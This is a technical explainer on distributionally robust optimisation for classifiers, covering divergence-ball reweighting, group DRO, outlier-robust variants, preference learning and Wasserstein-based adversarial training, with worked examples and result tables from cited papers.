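When the ambiguity set is a φ-divergence ball, the adversary puts more weight on the training points the classifier gets wrong. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that in classification this method mostly aims at the same classifier as ordinary training, rather than trading some ordinary accuracy for protection against shifts, as one would expect. Later methods make the adversary reweight whole groups of examples, which can change the classifier a great deal.

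### The worst case under 0-1 loss

Let rᵢ be the factor by which the adversary multiplies the weight of example i. For a fixed classifier with losses ℓᵢ, the adversary solves

$$\max_{r \geq 0}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N r_i \ell_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \varphi(r_i) \leq \delta, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N r_i = 1$$

where δ is the radius. With 0-1 loss, every error costs the same, so the adversary gains nothing by favouring one misclassified example over another. Because φ is convex, uneven weights would only waste budget. All the errors can therefore share one factor r₁, and all the correct examples another factor r₀.

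Take the chi-square divergence, φ(r) = (r − 1)², and let R be the classifier's ordinary error rate. If r₁ = 1 + a, the factors average 1 only when r₀ = 1 − aR/(1 − R). The budget constraint becomes

$$R a^2 + (1-R)\left(\frac{aR}{1-R}\right)^2 = \frac{a^2 R}{1-R} \leq \delta$$

The largest allowed a is √(δ(1 − R)/R), so the worst-case error Rr₁ is

$$R + \sqrt{\delta R(1-R)}$$

This is the variance penalty again, since the variance of the 0-1 loss is R(1 − R). The formula holds as long as r₀ is nonnegative, that is, when R ≤ 1/(1 + δ). For larger R, the adversary can remove every correctly classified example and force an error of 100%.

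With δ = 0.25, a classifier with a 10% error has a worst-case error of 25%, because the adversary multiplies the weight of its errors by 2.5 and that of its correct examples by 0.83. A classifier with a 20% error has a worst-case error of 40%. For any pair of classifiers, the one with the lower error also has the lower worst-case error, because the formula rises with R over its whole valid range.

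Hu and colleagues' first theorem extends this to every φ-divergence. If a classifier's worst-case error is below 100%, it is lower than another classifier's exactly when its ordinary error is also lower, so the two criteria have the same minimisers. The theorem requires the 0-1 loss but no assumptions about the model or the data, and it holds both for the true distribution and for a sample. A designer who chooses a regularisation strength by worst-case error will therefore make the same choice as one who uses ordinary error.

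The classifier with the lowest ordinary error is already minimax against this adversary, but the adversary is a poor model of the shifts that designers worry about.

### Surrogate losses become steeper

Designers train on surrogate losses, which are larger for some errors than for others, and the adversary can exploit the difference. Hu and colleagues' second theorem covers an idealised case in which the designer knows the training distribution and may use any function as a classifier. It assumes that the function φ is differentiable and that a low surrogate loss guarantees a low error rate. The surrogate must also depend only on the margin or, with several classes, treat the classes alike. Under these assumptions, the minimax classifier predicts the same labels as the best classifier for the training distribution, at least on the inputs to which the adversary gives weight.

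Suppose 70% of the labels at a single input are +1 but the classifier predicts −1. The classifier's loss is then higher on the +1 examples, so the adversary gives them at least as much weight as the others, and +1 is still the more common label after reweighting. Predicting +1 would give a lower loss under those weights, so a minimax classifier can't predict −1.

The third theorem allows finite data and any model that gradient methods can train, including a neural network, as long as the loss is differentiable and the output is a single real-valued score. Every stationary point of the worst-case training problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training on a steeper loss. This is because the adversary's weight on an example never falls as its loss rises, and multiplying each gradient by such a weight has the same effect as changing the loss. For convex losses and linear models, the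 stationary point is the global optimum of both problems.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives a neat example. There the adversary's weights are proportional to e^(ℓ/γ), where γ depends on the radius. If γ = 1 and the loss is logistic, the weight at margin m is proportional to 1 + e⁻ᵐ, and

$$(1 + e^{-m}) \cdot \frac{-e^{-m}}{1 + e^{-m}} = -e^{-m}$$

which is the slope of the exponential loss. Robust logistic regression then amounts to training on AdaBoost's loss. A mislabelled example with a margin of −5 has a logistic loss of 5 and an exponential loss of 148, so a method that was supposed to add robustness makes the classifier more sensitive to wrong labels.

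Hu and colleagues conclude that the steeper loss does more harm than good. Their experiments support this conclusion, since with linear classifiers the reweighting method had a higher average test error than ordinary training on all eight data sets, by 0.1 to 5.6 points. But the third theorem doesn't prove the conclusion, because within a limited family of classifiers two losses can lead to different boundaries, and the steeper loss may lead to one that serves a neglected group better.

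### Giving whole categories the same weight

Hu and colleagues blame the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately. Their remedy is to have the user sort the examples into categories, such as classes, subtypes or sources of data, and make the adversary apply one factor to each category. If category z has share p_z and error rate R_z, the worst-case error for a chi-square ball of moderate radius is

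$$R + \sqrt{\delta \sum_z p_z (R_z - R)^2}$$

The penalty now depends on how unevenly the errors fall across categories. Compare the classifier from the earlier hospital example, with error rates of 2% and 30% on the two machines, with one that errs on 6% of the scans from either machine. The radius is again 4.3:

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Worst case, scans reweighted separately | Worst case, machines reweighted |
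|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 30% | 3.4% | 41% | 16% |
| 6% and 6% | 6% | 55% | 6% |

Only the restricted adversary gives a reason to prefer the even classifier.

The first experiments used the classes as the categories. On Adult, a set of census records, the structured method cut the worst-case error over class proportions from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. It lowered the worst-case error on seven of the eight data sets and made no difference to it on the other, a set of satellite images. The test used the same adversary as the training, so these results don't show that real shifts take this form.

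### Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

Often the designer doesn't know the groups. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a speech recogniser that works badly for minority accents, when the company has no data on who has which accent. The paper uses the unrestricted chi-square adversary. A group that makes up a share α of the population is a reweighting of the population, with factors between 0 and 1/α. A large enough chi-square ball therefore contains every group of at least that size, and the worst-case loss over the ball bounds the loss of each one.

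"Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization" sets the radius of the chi-square ball to (1/α − 1)², where α is the smallest group's share of the data. For a group of 20% the radius is 16, which is larger than necessary. Shifting all the weight to that group multiplies each example's weight by a factor that lies between 0 and 5 and averages 1. The mean square of such a factor is at most 5, so its variance, which is the chi-square divergence, is at most 4, and a radius of 4 is enough. The difference matters for 0-1 loss. If the overall error is 5% and all of it falls on that group, the group's error is 25%. The chi-square bound on that error is 49% at a radius of 4 and 92% at a radius of 16.

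Hashimoto and colleagues accept Hu and colleagues' point that the bound can be loose for classification, but reply that it is still valid and is close to exact when people in the same group have similar losses. In training, they minimise the average of max(0, ℓ − η)², which ignores every example whose loss ℓ is below a threshold η.

They also worried that users who got bad results would leave, so the next model would have fewer examples from those users' group and serve it worse. In a simulation with two groups that needed different linear boundaries, ordinary logistic regression usually lost accuracy on the shrinking group rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining, while the robust version stayed at about 80%. Hu and colleagues' second theorem doesn't apply here, because no linear classifier can suit both groups perfectly.

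In the other test, paid workers used a text autocomplete system to retype tweets in African-American or Standard American English, then rated it. With robust training, estimated median satisfaction for the minority dialect rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%, while results for the other dialect got slightly worse. The researchers simulated the long-run effects from these answers instead of running a live service. They also warn against using the method for loans or admissions, because the high-loss examples it favours may not belong to the people who have historically suffered discrimination.

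Another way to do without group labels is to use a model as the adversary. In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) trained a language model to assign the weights, which limits how arbitrarily they can vary between texts. In one test, they added "so," to the start of 95% of negative film reviews and 5% of positive ones. Ordinary training produced a classifier that relied on the added word and had 2% accuracy on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy was 28% when examples were reweighted separately, 35% with the learned adversary, and 68% with a method that was given the group labels.

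The learned adversary is hard to train, and average accuracy in that test fell from 95% to 84%. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022) replaces the language model with a network that outputs the weights directly. This worked better on noisy data than separate reweighting did, but training a second network adds computation. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) restricts the adversary to a chosen family of generators but allows any reference model that can produce samples.

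### Group DRO

If the training data do have group labels, the designer can let the adversary choose any mixture of the groups. The expected loss is linear in the mixing proportions, so the worst mixture puts everything on the worst group, and the problem is

$$\min_f\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

In *group DRO*, the adversary reweights groups of examples. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) made this practical for neural networks. Its algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it exponentially with the group's loss, and updates the network using those weights. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

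They tested it on three tasks with a misleading cue. In Waterbirds, the network must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the network decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

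| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, default settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, default settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |
| Ordinary training, tuned | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Equal-group sampling, tuned | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO, tuned | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

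With default settings, group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three tasks. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, and when the loss is zero on every example, the adversary can't raise it by reweighting. The networks still failed on new images from the rare group.

With strong regularisation, the adversary's reweighting affects the classifier again. Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early or, on Waterbirds, used a penalty on the weights 10,000 times the usual strength, so the network could no longer fit every training example. Ordinary training then concentrated its errors in the rare group, and group DRO reduced those errors. Average accuracy was between 1.4 and 3.5 points lower with tuned group DRO than with tuned ordinary training.

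Models also overfit small groups more. Adding C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples, where C is a tunable constant, makes the adversary put more weight on small groups. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### Outliers

An adversary who looks for high losses will find mislabelled and corrupted examples as well as neglected groups. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed the effect on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. Two reweighting methods did worse than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next. After the researchers removed the 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples that an ordinary model fitted worst, both methods became accurate and stable. When the researchers then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, both methods became inaccurate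 and unstable again, while ordinary training was barely affected.

Their remedy, DORO, discards the share ε of examples with the highest losses at each step, since these are likely outliers, and lets the adversary reweight the rest. For example, the adversary may average the highest 10% of the remaining losses, a measure known as *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR). With 1,000 examples and ε = 1%, DORO drops the ten highest losses and averages the highest 99 of the remaining 990. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent.

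| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. DORO helped in every case, although some of the gains are within the margin of error. The methods don't use group labels in training, but the researchers used these labels to select the final models and found no satisfactory way to do so without them.

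A high loss doesn't show whether an example is wrong or just rare. Hashimoto and colleagues left this problem open, and DORO resolves it only when the outliers have higher losses than the minority. The smallest group in Zhai and colleagues' version of CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, so discarding 1% could remove all of it. Group DRO is less exposed to bad labels, because a few of them have little effect on the average loss of a large group, but they could still matter in a group of 56 images. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) addresses both problems together in models that predict the time until an event.

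### Is group DRO better than simple reweighting?

The obvious method that takes less computation is to sample every group equally often, but it doesn't account for some groups being harder than others. In Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison, group DRO beat it by 3 to 13 points. They also proved that, for convex losses and a convex, compact family of models, the group DRO solution is one of the minimisers of the weighted loss for some fixed set of group weights. For neural networks such weights may not exist, and finding them in the convex case means solving the minimax problem anyway.

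Recent evidence is less one-sided. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists worst-group accuracies for group DRO and simple reweighting on four data sets. Group DRO leads on the same three tasks as before, but its figures for them are identical to those of Sagawa and colleagues, so they add no independent support. On the fourth data set, CivilComments, simple reweighting has 72.0% and group DRO 70.0%, a gap no larger than the error bars.

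The method of balancing the groups also matters. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that, in networks with more parameters than they need to fit the data, discarding majority examples can work where raising the weight of minority examples fails. Another option that takes little computation is to train a network normally and then retrain only its last layer on held-out data with groups of equal size. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that the gain comes mainly from the better balance of the held-out data. Last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the held-out examples, while group DRO needs them for the whole training set.

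Simple reweighting can also fail. In one test in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), a decision tree missed positive cases at almost the same rate in two groups. Reweighting opened a gap of 4.3 points between the two rates, while overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points.

Both approaches depend on the designer choosing the right groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that, for both group DRO and resampling, some groupings improve worst-group accuracy and others reduce it. The designer also needs enough minority examples to tune the method. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that the original studies often used plenty of them for validation. When Delzer and Bender made such examples scarce, tuning became unreliable. Methods that use explanations of a model's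 decisions to find the misleading cue generally did better than group DRO or last-layer retraining.

Group DRO seems worth trying when the groups are known, labelled and unequally difficult. Equal sampling is a strong baseline, and group DRO's large advantage on MultiNLI may not carry over to other tasks.

### Learning from human preferences

Developers often train language models on comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two answers. They commonly give each answer a score and apply the logistic loss to the difference between the scores. This is binary classification with a single real-valued output, so Hu and colleagues' third theorem applies. An adversary who reweights individual comparisons just makes the loss steeper, which gives careless ratings more influence.

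Group DRO avoids this by reweighting groups of raters, but its solution may not be what the developer wants. Suppose 80% of raters always prefer the shorter of two answers and the other 20% always prefer the longer one. If the model can't tell which group a rater belongs to, ordinary training teaches it to predict a preference for the shorter answer with 80% probability. The log loss is then 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. Group DRO equalises the losses at 0.69 by giving each answer a probability of 50%, so the model learns no preference from the ratings.

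Differences in noise between groups cause another problem. If both groups prefer the same answer, but one picks it 95% of the time and the other only 60%, the noisier group has the higher loss even when the model makes the best prediction for that group. Group DRO therefore predicts 60% for everyone, so the least consistent raters determine the model's confidence. Subtracting each group's unavoidable loss would fix this, but the developer would have to estimate that loss.

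*STaR-DRO* (2026) shows a similar gap between loss and quality in supervised fine-tuning of a model that assigns codes and sub-codes rather than learning preferences. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, standard DRO reduced the average group loss but lowered F1, a score that balances missed labels against false ones, by 2.1 points for codes and 1.4 for sub-codes. A version with more stable weights raised both F1 scores by 1.1 points.

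## When is adversarial training a game over distributions, and how well does it work?

A reweighting adversary can only change how often existing examples occur, but a real attacker, such as a spammer, alters the examples themselves. The usual defence for neural networks is *adversarial training*, which trains the network on inputs altered to raise its loss. If the search for the worst alteration is exact, adversarial training is a DRO problem. For deep networks the search is almost never exact, so adversarial training is a useful heuristic that usually lacks the minimax guarantee.

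### Spammers and missing features

Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and co-authors modelled spam filtering as a game in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). Their filter scores an email by adding up the evidence from its words, and their spammer incurs a penalty for each change, such as adding a word. The spammer's best response is the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that gets the email past the filter. If the filter blocks scores above 5 and a spam email scores 6, adding one word worth −1.5 is enough. The designer anticipates this and builds a second filter, which also blocks an innocent-looking email if it is more likely to be disguised spam than a genuine message.

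Each side moves only once, because computing an equilibrium was too hard. The second filter is therefore a best response to a spammer who is still attacking the first one, and the spammer can adapt again.

In *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006), Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis trained classifiers for the worst case instead of trying to predict the attack. Their adversary may delete any K features from each example. In a linear classifier, feature j contributes y·wⱼxⱼ to the margin m, so the worst deletion removes the K largest positive contributions, whose sum is s_K. The worst-case hinge loss is then max(0, 1 − m + s_K), which is still convex in the weights.

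Suppose four words contribute 1.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 to an email's margin. Deleting the top two leaves a margin of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1. If each word contributed 0.7 instead, the full margin would fall from 3.0 to 2.8, but deleting two words would leave 1.4 and no loss. Training against this adversary therefore spreads the weight over many features.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial risk

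In 2013, Christian Szegedy and co-authors showed that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. The altered image is called an *adversarial example*. *Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) describes the attack as a search for the input with the highest loss within a distance ε of the original, where ε is meant to keep the change imperceptible.

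The *fast gradient sign method* is a one-step attack. It treats the loss as linear near the original input and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The effects of these small changes on the loss add up. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If the loss has a slope of 0.01 in each of them, changing each by 8/255 raises the loss by almost 1.

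The *adversarial risk* is the expected loss when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\max_{\|x' - X\| \leq \varepsilon} \ell(f(x'), Y)\right]$$

Aleksander Madry and co-authors proposed minimising this quantity in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They approximated the inner maximum with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeats the step

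$$x' \leftarrow \Pi\left[x' + s \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'} \ell(f(x'), y)\right)\right]$$

where s is the step size and Π moves the result back within ε of the original whenever it strays outside. (Despite the name, the steps go up the loss.) After a fixed number of steps, the training algorithm updates the network on the perturbed inputs. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, use ten steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value. Each update then needs ten extra gradient calculations.

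### The transport cost that makes the problems equal

Adversarial training limits the change to each example, while a DRO adversary chooses a whole distribution. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved that the two problems are equivalent under a transport cost c_ε that takes only two values. The cost is zero for moving an input by at most ε without changing its label, and infinite for any other move. Any finite limit on the total cost therefore gives the same ambiguity set, which contains exactly the distributions that an attacker can produce by moving each example at most ε, including attacks that choose the destination at random.

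The worst expected loss over this set can't exceed the adversarial risk, because every unit of mass ends up within ε of where it started, and its loss there is at most the maximum over that ball. The adversary can also reach the adversarial risk by sending each example to the worst point in its ball. So

$$\sup_{Q:\ \mathrm{OT}_{c_\varepsilon}(Q, P) \leq \eta} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X), Y)] = R_\varepsilon(f) \quad \text{for every } \eta \geq 0$$

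Strong duality gives the same answer, since the inner maximum is the worst loss within ε for any positive multiplier, and the budget term vanishes as the multiplier falls to zero. Most of the proof shows that the attacker's choices form a valid probability distribution. The result requires a bounded loss that counts points on the decision boundary as errors, and the 0-1 loss meets this requirement for networks with continuous activations.

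An attacker facing a fixed classifier therefore gains nothing by randomising or by coordinating changes across examples. The distributional view matters more when the attacker must move first or when all examples share one budget.

### What a shared budget changes

As with the hinge loss, a limit on the average movement is harsher than the same limit on each example. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, derived a formula for the difference under the 0-1 loss. Let η be the distance from the boundary to the nearest correctly classified example. For a small enough average budget ε,

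$$\text{worst-case error} = \text{training error} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}$$

In the earlier five-point example, the nearest point is at distance 1 from the boundary. An average budget of 0.1 lets the adversary move half of that point's mass to the boundary, which gives an error of 10%. If each point can instead move by at most 0.1, the adversary causes no errors.

The formula also identifies the best classifier. If ε is small enough, this is the one with the lowest training error, with ties broken by the largest η. It is the maximum-margin classifier that support vector machines look for. For larger ε, the best classifier maximises the average of its smallest margins, and ε determines how many margins the average includes.

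For linear classifiers, the problem becomes minimising a regularised *ramp loss*, which is a hinge loss with a cap. The cap limits the influence of a mislabelled example far on the wrong side, and in Ho-Nguyen and Wright's experiments this made training more resistant to wrong labels than training with the hinge loss. The ramp loss isn't convex, but standard descent methods appeared to find the global minimum. The paper proves that this minimum is the only stationary point for one class of spherically symmetric distributions, but real data is much more varied.

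The right limit depends on the attacker. If any change below some threshold will escape notice, the limit should apply to each example. A shared budget better models a spammer with a fixed number of hours to rewrite emails.

### Fixing the price instead of the budget

Neither problem is tractable for a deep network in general. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, found a version that is tractable when the perturbations are small. They gave up choosing the budget and fixed the adversary's price per unit of transport instead. The classifier with parameters θ then minimises the average of a penalised surrogate,

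$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \sup_z\ \left\{\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0)\right\}$$

This is the inner maximum in the duality formula, with γ in place of λ. *On Adversarial Robustness and the Use of Wasserstein Ascent-Descent Dynamics* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2023) interprets a coefficient like γ as the inverse of the attacker's budget, so a low γ means a strong attacker.

A high γ makes the inner problem easy. Suppose the cost is half the squared distance, and let L be the smoothness constant of the loss, which is the fastest rate at which its gradient can change as the input moves. Along any straight line, the loss curves upwards at a rate of at most L, while the penalty curves upwards at exactly γ. If γ is above L, their difference always curves downwards, which makes it concave. It then has a single peak, and gradient ascent reaches it quickly. The argument doesn't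 require the loss to be convex or concave, so it also covers neural networks. (If the cost is the full squared distance, the threshold is L/2.)

A one-feature classifier with a weight of 4 and the logistic loss, for which L is 4, illustrates both sides of the threshold. Its boundary is at 0, and a positive example at 0.75 has a loss of 0.049.

| Price γ | Where gradient ascent stops | Penalised loss there | True maximum |
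|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.053, at 0.705 |
| 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.059 | 0.237, at −0.78 |

Here, the penalty at γ = 5 is large enough for gradient ascent to find the exact answer, but it also limits the adversary to moving the example by 0.045, which is too little to cause an error. At γ = 2.5, the best move takes the example across the boundary, but there are two peaks and gradient ascent stops at the nearer, lower one.

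### The algorithm and its certificate

Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a training example.
2. Starting from that example, run gradient ascent on the penalised loss to find a perturbed version.
3. Update the network's parameters using the gradient of the ordinary loss at the perturbed version.

The third part can treat the perturbed example as fixed. A small change in the parameters shifts the adversary's best response, but this shift has no first-order effect on the penalised loss because the best response is at a peak of that loss. Sinha and colleagues prove that for smooth losses and γ above the threshold, the algorithm approaches a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary training. If the ascent stops slightly short of the peak each time, some error remains however long training lasts, and this error grows as γ approaches L.

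The trained network comes with a bound on its worst-case loss. With high probability over the training sample, every θ, price γ and budget ρ satisfy

$$\text{worst-case loss within budget } \rho \text{ of } P_0 \ \leq\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta; z_i) + \gamma\rho + e_n$$

where P₀ is the true distribution and eₙ allows for sampling error. Apart from eₙ, the bound is tight when ρ equals the average transport cost of the adversary's moves on the training set. In the one-feature example with γ = 5, that cost is half of 0.045², or about 0.001. The bound is then 5 × 0.001 + 0.053 = 0.058, exactly the loss at the perturbed input.

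The bound's weak point is eₙ, which grows like √(d/n) for d parameters and n examples, and many networks have more parameters than examples. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the full bound may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave eₙ out of their plots. Without eₙ, the inequality still holds for perturbations of a particular test set, which is a more practical guarantee.

The certificate also bounds the cross-entropy loss, not the error rate. When the network predicts wrongly, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy on that example is at least 0.69. A certified loss of 0.2 therefore guarantees only an error rate of at most 0.2/0.69, or about 29%.

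The argument requires a finite L. ReLU, the most common activation function, outputs max(0, t). Its slope jumps at zero, so a ReLU network has no finite L. Sinha and colleagues used exponential linear units, which remove the jump by replacing the flat part of ReLU with eᵗ − 1.

### What the experiments found

Sinha and colleagues compared ordinary training, the fast gradient method and their own method on a toy problem, using very small networks to separate one class from a ring formed by the other. Only their method with smooth activations produced an evenly round boundary. With ReLU, the boundary bulged in some directions, where the network was more sensitive to perturbations.

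The main classification test used the MNIST handwritten digits. All the methods had at least 99% accuracy on clean images, so training for robustness at this level barely reduced clean accuracy. The penalised method made fewer errors under PGD attacks than ordinary training or three other kinds of adversarial training. The inner problem was concave for 98% of the training images, so the theory didn't cover the other 2%.

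After the researchers halved γ, concavity failed for more than 10% of the images, and the methods became harder to tell apart. The penalised method, trained against perturbations limited in Euclidean distance, did worse under large perturbations than networks trained against strong attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel. The evidence therefore supports the paper's claim about small perturbations but gives no reason to prefer the method for large ones.

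The most striking results come from a control task in which a program keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. The adversary perturbed the system's state during training, and the researchers then changed the physics. The table shows how many steps the program lasted, out of a maximum of 400.

| Environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
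| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The gains are large, but the only comparison is with a program that had no robust training at all.

Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training methods. Most of that time went to the inner search, which used 15 steps per example.

### Why the exact worst case is out of reach

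Each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off at a given input. In a region of inputs where the same units stay on, the network is linear, and the worst perturbation within that region is easy to find. But there can be too many regions to search, since 50 units can have up to 2⁵⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10¹⁵.

Sinha and colleagues, building on work by Guy Katz and co-authors, show that finding worst-case perturbations is NP-hard for ReLU networks when each input value may vary within a fixed range. The proof uses 3-SAT, a standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of logical conditions. It converts any such list into a ReLU network whose loss reaches a certain level only if the conditions can all hold at once. A fast algorithm for finding worst-case perturbations would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

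This result covers networks built for the proof, so a particular trained network may be easier. Smooth activations help only when γ is also high. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, argue that real networks rarely meet this condition. Loose upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant reach about a million for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and bounding how fast the slope changes is generally no easier. A γ high enough to be safe would keep the perturbed images so close to the originals that robust training would be almost the same as ordinary training.

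So designers use a lower γ or a hard limit, and accept an approximate adversary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues bound the effect on training when the loss is convex in the parameters. After H steps, the worst-case loss exceeds the best achievable by at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks like 1/√H. The second is the average amount by which the adversary fell short of its maximum, and more training does not reduce it.

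Testing has a worse problem: when one attack fails, another might still succeed. The measured error is therefore only a lower bound on the adversarial risk, while a guarantee needs an upper bound. Some defences have looked strong only because their gradients gave attacks no useful direction, so researchers now usually test with AutoAttack, a collection of attacks that includes one based on random search, which doesn't use gradients. AutoAttack is much less likely than PGD to make a weak defence look strong, but it still can't prove that a classifier is robust.

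### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training also generalises badly, a problem called *robust overfitting*. Tian and Mao report that a network can make almost no errors on perturbed CIFAR-10 training images and still misclassify up to 44% of perturbed test images. An ordinary network that fits its clean training images equally well misclassifies only about 4% of clean test images.

The ambiguity set does nothing to prevent this. The set is centred on the training sample, and its radius represents the strength of the attack, with no separate allowance for sampling error.

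Tian and Mao studied the distributions that the adversary produces during training. The adversary's best response changes as the network changes, so the network is effectively training on a moving distribution. They saved the perturbed images at various checkpoints and trained a fresh network on each set in the ordinary way. On CIFAR-10, the fresh network's test error rose from 3.6% at the 80th checkpoint to 23.9% at the 120th, just as robust overfitting set in. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 19% to 49%. On MNIST, where there was no robust overfitting, it stayed low throughout.

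The later perturbations were smaller but pointed in more varied directions, and Tian and Mao prove a generalisation bound that gets worse as perturbations of nearby inputs spread out. The two errors also rose and fell together when Tian and Mao varied the penalty on the network's weights. This is good evidence that the adversary's later distributions are harder to learn, but it doesn't show that they cause the overfitting. The network memorising its training images could cause both the harder distributions and the overfitting.

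Other researchers have blamed sharp minima, labels that no longer fit the perturbed images, and examples with unusually high or low losses. According to Tian and Mao, remedies based on these ideas reduced robust test error by only a few percent. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, who drew attention to the problem in 2020, found that stopping training early matched the gains from nearly all recent improvements to adversarial training.

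A DRO remedy is to account for sampling error separately, by letting the adversary reweight the examples as well as perturb them. Amine Bennouna, Ryan Lucas and Bart Van Parys did this in *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (2023) and report better results than standard adversarial training. The method has to act before the network fits every perturbed example, because reweighting losses of zero has no effect, as Sagawa and colleagues found with group DRO.

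### Better adversaries from optimal transport

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried to improve the approximate adversary itself. They start from the fact that an optimal adversary produces its distribution with the least possible transport. Suppose it moves one point from 0 to 2 and leaves another at 1, for a total squared distance of 4. Moving the first point to 1 and the second to 2 produces the same distribution with a total of 2, so the original plan wasn't optimal. Ordinary gradient ascent, which treats each example separately, can make this mistake when the data have two or more dimensions.

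They propose two remedies. *Multi-start particle ascent* runs gradient ascent on a batch of examples and lets each example switch to another's destination if that gives a higher penalised loss. It provably approaches the true maximum as the batch grows, but the batch size needed grows exponentially with dimension. The second method trains another network to produce the perturbations and defines them through the gradient of a convex function, which rules out wasted transport.

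The table shows accuracy in percent for a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10. The attacks may move each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newer collections of similar photographs. The last column is the average accuracy over corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated weather.

| Training method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Corrupted |
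|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 14.8 | 0.2 | 87.1 | 83.1 | 81.9 |
| Limit on each image (Madry's method) | 90.1 | 53.4 | 50.3 | 80.3 | 76.8 | 79.9 |
| Penalised, simple gradient ascent | 90.1 | 52.4 | 48.9 | 80.3 | 76.2 | 79.2 |
| Penalised, multi-start | 91.4 | 55.3 | 54.5 | 82.2 | 78.5 | 83.2 |
| Penalised, convex network | 91.4 | 58.1 | 57.7 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 82.8 |

The convex-network method was 7 points more accurate than Madry's under AutoAttack, but took about six times as long to train. Its accuracy was only slightly lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, which suggests that its robustness isn't an artefact of uninformative gradients.

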